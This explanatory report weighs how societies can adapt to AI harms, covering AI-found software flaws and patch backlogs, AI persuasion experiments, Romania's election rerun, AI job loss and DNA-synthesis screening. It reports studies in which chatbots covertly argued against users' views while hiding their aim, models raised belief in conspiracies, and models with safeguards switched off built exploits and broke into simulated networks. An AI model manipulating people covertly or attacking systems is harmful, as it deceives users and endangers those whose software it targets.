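VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software vulnerabilities, published the harshest count. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November, and that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The post calls this "a staggering failure".

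Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that shows more of the steps between finding a flaw and fixing it. Its figures for the same day look better, but still not good.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
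| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 37,966 candidates are suspected flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Software maintainers can't be expected to fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so a fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that they have patched, which is 629 of 5,087, or about 12%. VulnCheck's figures imply 0.6%.

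The ledger and the dashboard also show different numbers of fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421, and suspected that the records were poorly checked. Part of the gap may be recent fixes that are not yet in the ledger, because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw for a while so that users can update first. Under the convention it follows, the wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if that comes sooner.

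Both counts cover only open-source software, so they leave out any fixes Apple or Microsoft may have made to their own private code using Mythos. The ledger must also be missing some open-source fixes, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox alone, more than the ledger's total for all projects.

The partners may therefore have fixed far more than the public figures suggest, but outsiders can't check. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. That claim is compatible with Epoch's finding, which is mostly about building attacks.

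The trend on Anthropic's own dashboard is worrying even without VulnCheck's interpretation. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about 3, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped.

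Patching may well speed up. Writing a patch takes time, and many of the reports were probably only weeks old, because in October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November totals, so the figures for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable.

Reporting flaws to maintainers is also a bottleneck. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that the firms had checked. Though some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the same independent check, which leaves the checking to the people who already have the least time.

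Some of the reports don't need urgent attention. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities and rated six as minor. It had yet to assess the other nine. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and knows of attackers using only two.

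VulnCheck presents this as evidence that Glasswing's findings are underwhelming. But if the flaws are minor, leaving them open for a few months does little harm, which weakens VulnCheck's other criticism. The low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were never much use to attackers or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

### One hundred developers and one maintainer

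Projects differ greatly, which averages don't show. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had more than 100 developers working for about two months on the hardening effort that produced those 271 fixes, or fewer than three per developer.

The free program radare2, which people use to take other software apart and see how it works, is a hobby project with over a million lines of code and one maintainer. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is the maintainer's account of signing up for OSS Scanner in October and receiving 372 reports two weeks later. The maintainer tested them and found no false alarms.

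How long it takes to work through such a list depends on the number of fixes a day. The table also gives the time for 1,500 findings, because pancake's list later grew to about that length.

| Fixes a day | Time for 372 reports | Time for 1,500 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 days | 1,500 days |
| 3 | 124 days | 500 days |
| 50 | about 7 days | 30 days |

Epoch's lag of six to seven months is roughly 180 to 210 days. A maintainer who fixes three flaws a day would finish the original list with two or three months to spare, while a maintainer who fixes only one a day would get about halfway through it. If the lag is four months, or about 122 days, even three a day is slightly too slow.

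pancake did far better than any of this. NowSecure, pancake's employer, set aside a couple of weeks for the work, and pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days with the help of several AI models. That is 50 a day. AI can therefore relieve the bottleneck that it creates, at the price of relying on it more.

This pace probably can't last, however. Anthropic had sent a suggested patch with each report, but the patches often fixed only the symptom and left similar bugs nearby. When pancake looked for those too, one report could lead to four more. The list of about 1,500 includes duplicates, but also problems that would need a broader redesign and can't be fixed at a rate of 50 a day. Most volunteer maintainers also don't have an employer who will give them two weeks for this work.

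The reports reached pancake about two months after the release of GLM-5.3. The project had some head start, because pancake had fixed an earlier batch of bugs found through Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. But for these 372 flaws, the buffer had arguably ended before work on them began. Whether GLM-5.3 could have found them is unknown.

### A fix that nobody has installed

A patch protects people only once they have installed it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. In Epoch AI's browser test, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

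Setting up and testing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, so such attacks were not yet cheap or easy for beginners. Similar spending produced no successful attack on Google Chrome. The researchers reported a further flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it. Still, both browsers send out updates once a week, and the fastest attack took GLM-5.3 only 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

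Browsers are close to the best case for fast patching because they usually update themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. Security teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes something, and many patches require switching the system off for a while, which a hospital can't do at just any time.

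The buffer therefore has to cover a whole chain of delays:

time needed = finding the flaw + checking and reporting it + writing the fix + releasing it + installing it

Suppose open models lag by 180 days, the first two steps take 60 days in total, and the last two take 30. The maintainer then has 90 days to write fixes. At three fixes a day, the maintainer can fix 270 of the 372 flaws, leaving 102 open when attackers get the capability. Hiring more programmers would help with those, but so would faster checking or installation, which might be cheaper.

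### The next buffer starts before the last one's work is done

Frontier models have become better at cyberattacks since April. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. The network had fairly strong security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. In April, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

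The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Real defenders can notice an intruder and cut off its access. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

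If the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models with similar abilities could arrive around mid-2027. Defenders would be preparing for them while thousands of reports from the first round were still open. Toner worried about several new kinds of attack arriving close together, but successive versions of the same kind can also overload defenders.

There is little public evidence that GLM-5.3 has caused serious harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts and for Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defences can cope with a sudden improvement in attackers' tools. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

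### Encryption takes longer to repair

A maintainer can sometimes fix a software bug in an afternoon, but replacing an encryption method can take years, so a six-month buffer would cover only a small part of that work.

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Anyone who can factor the number can read the messages it protects or forge signatures. In February 2020, researchers factored an RSA challenge number 829 bits long, a record at the time.

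The number field sieve is the standard way to factor numbers of this size. By its textbook formula, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes hundreds of billions of times as much work as the 829-bit one. Faster use of the same method therefore threatens old equipment with short keys far more than it threatens a bank's website. Some of that equipment may be hard to update.

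A better method of breaking encryption would be more serious. Suppose an AI model found one, and its developer told only the government and a few software makers, to give them time to replace the old encryption.

That would be a buffer of the kind Toner recommends, but nobody outside could judge whether it was long enough, because the details would be secret. The repair would also be harder than a software patch. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can rely on it, and the old one may be built into bank cards, cars and industrial machinery. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once the method is broken, even if the encryption has been changed by then.

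### How to tell whether defenders are keeping up

A useful measure of whether the delay is long enough would be the number of confirmed flaws still open that the maintainers themselves rate as serious. If defenders were keeping up, that number would fall between one frontier model and the next. The number of flaws found is a much weaker measure, and so is the number patched if the patches are for minor bugs. The public figures don't separate out serious flaws, but the total backlog tripled between May and November.

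Researchers could also test the buffer directly by running each highly capable open-weight model, when it comes out, against the current versions of important software and counting how many of the flaws it finds were already known to defenders. If Glasswing worked, that number should be very low. The browser experiment came close to this test, and Chrome withstood the attacks but Firefox didn't.

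Such a test would need to include small projects like radare2 as well as those with a hundred developers, because large companies build their products on small open-source components. It would also need to use the versions that hospitals and power companies run, which may be months behind the latest. The time between publishing a fix and installing it should be shorter than the time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. For Firefox it was sometimes longer, even with weekly updates.

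The Glasswing partners could settle part of the argument by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed in their own products, and when, without describing any that are still open. The AI Security Institute's next test of attacks would be more informative if a security team defended the network, preferably with its own AI tools. Investigators who report real attacks could record whether the attacker used a flaw that defenders already knew about. If most successful attacks on hospitals in 2027 used flaws that had been reported in 2026, the delay gave defenders enough warning but too little time to act on it.

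## Which AI harms societies can adjust to after they appear

Defenders often learn about a software flaw only when an attacker uses it, and then they fix it. This kind of reactive adaptation avoids spending money on threats that never materialise, but it only works for harms that people can notice, survive and at least partly undo.

### Five tests

There is no standard way to tell which AI harms a society can deal with after they appear. The five questions below combine points that researchers have made separately about AI, climate change and human extinction.

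1. Do people notice the harm and trace it to its cause? Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse. They suggest incident reports and watermarks on AI-generated content as ways to track it.
2. Does the harm spread more slowly than the response? Toner's adaptation buffer depends on this comparison. If a response takes a year to work, a harm that doubles every year is twice as large by then, while one that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large.
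3. Is the damage bounded and repairable? The IPCC's hard limits to adaptation are cases where it isn't. Bernardi and colleagues add that some AI harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even for a short time.
4. Do the institutions that must respond still work? A response needs organisations with enough money, expertise and authority to carry it out, and the harm may damage those organisations too.
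5. Is anyone left to learn from it? The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work against a threat to humanity's survival. Scher and colleagues make the same point about AI.

Some of the tests are stricter than others. A government can get better at noticing a harm, and money can often speed up a response, but no one can adapt if there are no survivors. Even if a harm passes all five tests, waiting for it to appear may be unwise. Bangladesh learned from the 1970 cyclone, but only after about 300,000 people had died.

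### How far AI can move people's opinions

Persuasion isn't always harmful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The worry is that AI could be very good at both.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

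The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI models moved people another 4.6 points beyond that. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

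The AI models seem to have won mainly by giving more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Much of the harm from a misleading conversation may therefore fade on its own, unless the person votes or signs something first.

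The participants had also agreed to take part in a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A real campaign has to get people's attention first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
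- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

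This is reassuring about how far a chatbot can covertly shift people's opinions, but less so about whether anyone would notice. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. By the usual statistical standards, a pollster would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to detect a one-point difference between a biased chatbot's users and everyone else. Even then, the chatbot might not be the cause, because its users might have differed from other people to begin with. A shift that small could still decide a close referendum if the chatbot had enough users.

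In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence that the advertisements had little effect, since Republicans might have done even worse without them.

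The number of people who will listen seems to limit AI persuasion more than the quality of its arguments does. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used AI chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 170 to 340 people out of 100,000 targeted voters. Campaigns send such texts partly to hear from voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), so persuasion wasn't necessarily the only aim.

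### Labels, warnings and corrections

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label disclosing this on 1,500 British adults shortly before the rule took effect. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label gave people no new information, because 98–99% of every group recognised that they had been talking to an AI.

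A fuller disclosure worked much better. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. But this only works if the campaign is honest about its own chatbot, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be.

People can be given a general warning about AI persuasion without the cooperation of the campaign using it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. When a model then tried to change participants' political views, those who had been warned moved about half as far as the others. The warning didn't significantly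 lower their general trust in AI.

That is a large benefit for one short paragraph. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the protection lasts. Warnings also don't always work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably make it less persuasive. This may be because facts can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but they seldom settle a political argument.

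In that experiment the AI was correcting false beliefs, so it was probably good that the warning failed. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, which suggests that people can repair this kind of damage if they know who needs the correction.

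Viewers may not realise that AI made a fake picture or video. Provenance systems attach a signed record to a file, showing where it came from and how it has been edited. The record helps viewers only if platforms keep it and show it to them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

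Media literacy lessons help some people more than others. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2020 that tips for spotting false news helped Americans and a highly educated group in India tell false headlines from mainstream ones, but didn't help a group in rural India. Teaching people to doubt what they see can also make it easier for a politician caught on a real recording to claim that it is fake. Bernardi and colleagues call this the "liar's dividend".

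### Rerunning an election

If manipulation has already affected a vote, the most direct remedy is to hold the vote again. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this only in extreme cases, with strong evidence of manipulation. Romania held a repeat vote in 2025.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Declassified documents had alleged covert online campaigning, foreign interference and illegal financing in Georgescu's favour, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. The case mainly involved coordinated social media accounts and money, not AI, but if chatbots had manipulated voters, a court would face the same choice between annulling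 the election and letting the result stand.

Officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, another far-right nationalist, won the first round but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, a centrist. Voters kept turning out after the annulment. International IDEA, which promotes democracy, puts turnout at 52.56% in the annulled round, 53.21% in the new first round and 64.72% in the run-off.

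The rerun didn't end the manipulation, however. ODIHR (2025), Europe's main election-monitoring body, found that disinformation again circulated widely. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Competitive Romanian presidential run-off, but campaign marred by hostile rhetoric* (2025), international observers reported persistent inauthentic behaviour online, which they said had affected public trust. Simion then alleged foreign interference and asked for the new result to be annulled too. When that failed, he called his defeat a coup, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Romania’s democracy in turmoil*.

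Losing candidates could easily abuse this remedy. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, stressed in *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate elections* (2025) that a court may annul an election only under certain circumstances and with multiple safeguards. Romania Insider believes the Romanian ruling broke most of the commission's principles, but the commission did not rule on the case.

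Romania replaced a suspect election with a competitive one in under six months. It could do so because it still had a functioning court, officials able to organise another vote and enough voters willing to take part. Manipulation that convinced most people that courts and elections were rigged would be much harder to remedy, because any rerun would look rigged too.

### Noticing job loss and finding its cause

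Job loss is easier to notice than covert persuasion because governments count jobs every month, but how much of it AI causes is harder to determine. US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

These reasons aren't reliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. The count also misses jobs that companies never advertise because AI can do the work.

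Using US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole US labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption. Both findings could be right, since young people in these occupations are a small share of all workers.

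The cause of a job loss matters less if help doesn't depend on it. Unemployment insurance can support a laid-off translator whether the employer bought an AI system or simply lost a client. But the US programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, required evidence that foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs. A similar programme for AI would need to determine whether AI had contributed to the layoffs, which economists still argue about.

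### What happened to towns that lost their factories

Rapid growth in Chinese imports in the 2000s caused what is probably the best-studied recent case of sudden job loss in the United States. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced more and less competition from these imports. The surge levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the areas that had faced the most competition still had lower employment rates and income per person. Relatively few people had moved away.

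*Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists and two others, finds that the number of jobs in an area can recover without the people who lost their jobs recovering too. Employment in the affected areas had more than recovered by 2019. But the new jobs were mostly in services, and they went largely to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully made up their lost earnings.

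Some of the damage from job loss is permanent. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50–100% in the year after a mass layoff and stayed somewhat higher for decades. They estimated that losing a job at 40 shortened a man's life by 1 to 1.5 years.

AI may affect different workers than Chinese imports did. Office workers in large cities often have more savings than factory workers and more employers nearby, which could help them adjust. But Chinese imports mostly replaced manufacturing jobs, so other industries could still hire. If AI became able to do many kinds of office work at about the same time, a laid-off accountant would have fewer places to look for work.

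### Whether retraining works

The usual proposal is to train people for other jobs, but the results of trials are mixed. In 2017, the research firm Mathematica published findings from one of the largest, which tested US federal employment programmes in 28 local areas. Jobseekers randomly offered one-to-one help from staff earned more afterwards. Also offering them money for training did not raise their earnings further within 30 months, though the benefits of training may take longer to appear.

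Programmes that train people for particular industries have done better. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The programmes raised earnings by between a tenth and two-fifths. But they served low-wage workers and screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a typical laid-off worker of 55 might gain less.

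Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance is more directly relevant to displaced workers. Hyman used the fact that some government investigators were more likely than others to approve a case. Workers whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose cases were denied, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the tenth year.

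Retraining can therefore work, but the evidence comes from an economy in which most other jobs stayed available. If AI improves quickly, a worker could finish a two-year course and find that AI now does the new job too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring skills to identify occupations at risk. This would help people avoid training for jobs that AI would soon do, if the forecasts were accurate.

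A government can replace workers' lost income more reliably than it can rebuild their careers through retraining. But the US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so widespread job loss would reduce that revenue just as more people needed help. It could tax the companies that profit from AI instead, if it had the political support.

A society can survive mass job loss and learn from it, but it may not act on what it learns. In 2018, Hyman showed that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, could help them. Congress later failed to renew the program, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

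### How six harms compare

The entries describe what would happen if a society waited for each harm to appear before responding. Those for persuasion and job loss are based mainly on the evidence above, while the other four are based more on argument.

| Harm | Noticed and traced? | Slower than the response? | Bounded and repairable? | Institutions still work? | Anyone left to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
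| Persuasion and synthetic media | Open persuasion, usually; covert, perhaps not | So far | Mostly, though an election is hard to undo | Yes, while people trust them | Yes |
| Job loss | The loss, yes; AI's share, often not | Unclear | Income, yes; careers, only partly | Probably | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Usually, but not always who did it | Often not | Usually | Usually, unless many fail at once | Yes |
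| Biological attack | The outbreak, yes; its source, perhaps not | Perhaps not | Deaths are permanent and could be very numerous | Under severe strain | Very probably |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps not until late | Unclear | Perhaps not | Less and less under human control | Yes, but perhaps without the power to act |
| Extinction | Perhaps too late to matter | No | No | No | No |

Researchers disagree about AI persuasion. Tadepalli thinks the midterms show that AI's success at persuading people in experiments doesn't carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues think campaigns, companies and governments with the most persuasive models could gain influence over everyone else. Their worry would be much more convincing if a field experiment found that a chatbot people used every day covertly moved votes by several points, especially if the effect lasted.

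The main disagreement about job loss is how fast it will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would let many workers retire or change jobs gradually. If employment fell within a year or two across many of the occupations most exposed to AI, societies would have far less time to respond. It would be even worse if the jobs people had retrained for also disappeared.

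Societies could adjust to cyberattacks more easily if maintainers began to fix serious flaws faster than new models found them. The air filters and sensors Buterin recommends for buildings would make a biological attack easier to contain, but people would have to install them before the attack.

The dispute over gradual disempowerment is partly about whether people would notice they were losing control while they could still reverse it. It would be encouraging if governments or companies found that they had handed over too much to AI systems and took important decisions back. If they found the mistake but could no longer manage without the systems, that would be a bad sign.

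Societies cannot adjust to extinction after it happens, but people disagree about whether smaller disasters would come first. Kapoor and Narayanan think they would. That view would be harder to defend if new models repeatedly had dangerous abilities that earlier ones had shown no sign of.

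## Biological attack and defences that must exist beforehand

In 2003 the respiratory disease SARS reached more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people. Health workers stopped it within months, without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Covid-19 was much harder to contain, partly because people could pass it on before they felt ill, and it killed millions.

A deliberately released disease could be worse than either, but it would very probably leave people alive to fight it. They would have to rely mainly on laboratories, masks and factories that already existed, because nobody can build a vaccine industry during an epidemic.

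### Checking orders for DNA

The earliest defence is to keep dangerous genetic material from people who would misuse it. Researchers often buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Screening is adaptation by the "holding fixed" test because it works the same way whatever AI the customer has used.

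IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene. It ranks DNA first, largely because an order shows what the buyer wants and who they are. The market is also fairly concentrated, with about 200 companies selling gene-length DNA, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the EU.

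Many companies still screen badly or not at all. Screening costs them money while the benefit goes to everyone else, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. But the cost is falling. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, while matching or exceeding a human reviewer's accuracy.

IFP's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A simplified version of its model shows why coverage matters so much. Suppose an attacker can't tell which companies screen and picks one at random. Let q be the chance that screening catches the order, which is the share of companies that screen multiplied by how often their screening works. Let s be the chance that getting caught ends the attempt, because the police step in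 or the attacker gives up. If the attacker otherwise tries again, the chance of eventually getting the material is

(1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − s))

The table assumes that screening works 90% of the time.

| Companies that screen | Attacker always tries again (s = 0) | Getting caught ends half of attempts (s = 0.5) | Getting caught ends 90% of attempts (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 84% | 75% |
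| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

In this example, refusing orders achieves nothing unless something also stops the attacker from trying again, so reporting suspicious orders matters as much as the screening software. In IFP's fuller model, which also includes attackers deterred from trying at all, patchy screening does little, and protection improves rapidly above 50–60% coverage.

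These results come from models rather than real attacks. More direct evidence comes from sending test orders to companies, as in EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project planned for 2024 and 2025. The organisers of several such tests have kept the results private for security reasons, but IFP, whose authors worked on one test and reviewed two others, says the results confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate.

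Screening software can improve quickly. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with screening providers on an update to catch sequences that AI had redesigned (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). The updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec, but an update helps only at companies that screen.

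### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American screening developed through a series of reactions. In the first, private companies began to develop safeguards after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The government issued its strongest policy so far on 5 November 2026.

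Under this policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the previous framework relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they screened orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening systems. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

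The U.S. DNA screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close that gap. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in calling for a law that requires screening and recordkeeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

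Britain has official screening guidance but no general legal duty to follow it. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which the American advocacy group ARI (2026) describes as must-pass legislation.

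IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely a rare catastrophe is. The costs are also uncertain. In its analysis of the options for the EU, RAND counts as a cost the value of legitimate research that scientists might delay, abandon or move abroad.

### Noticing an outbreak early

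If prevention fails, the next defence is to find the disease while few people have it. Infected people often shed the pathogen into the sewers before they see a doctor, and some never see one. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine. Britain recorded no case of paralysis in that outbreak.

If infections double every four days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected gives about 13 more days' warning than a system that detects it only when one in 100 is infected.

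Most sewage tests look for particular pathogens, so they can miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more because nearly all of the material comes from harmless sources. The United States has monitored wastewater nationally since 2020, but this misses the homes, about a fifth of the total, that aren't connected to a public sewer.

Clinics are the other main source of warnings. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, within weeks of its appearance, because a network of laboratories was already sequencing patients' samples. Other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which gives the next country that finds a new variant a reason not to report it. Britain adopted a new approach to monitoring biological threats in July, as part of the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological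 Security Strategy* (2026) progress report. The time it takes for an unusual result to reach someone who can act on it matters most, but few countries publish that figure.

### Masks and clean indoor air

Protective equipment and clean air work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials said the national stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe year. Reusable respirators would make a large reserve cheaper, because each can last for months or years.

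Outside a laboratory, masks work only if people wear them. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, where promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by only about 9%, but more than half the people in the villages that received masks still weren't wearing them properly. A well-fitted respirator should protect its wearer far better than a loose surgical mask.

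Cleaning indoor air doesn't require people to change their behaviour. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet lamps to kill pathogens. In a South African tuberculosis hospital, Matsie Mphaphlele and colleagues piped air from the wards to two groups of guinea pigs on alternate days. One group got the air when ultraviolet lamps near the ward ceilings were on, and the other when they were off. The lamps cut infections by about 80%.

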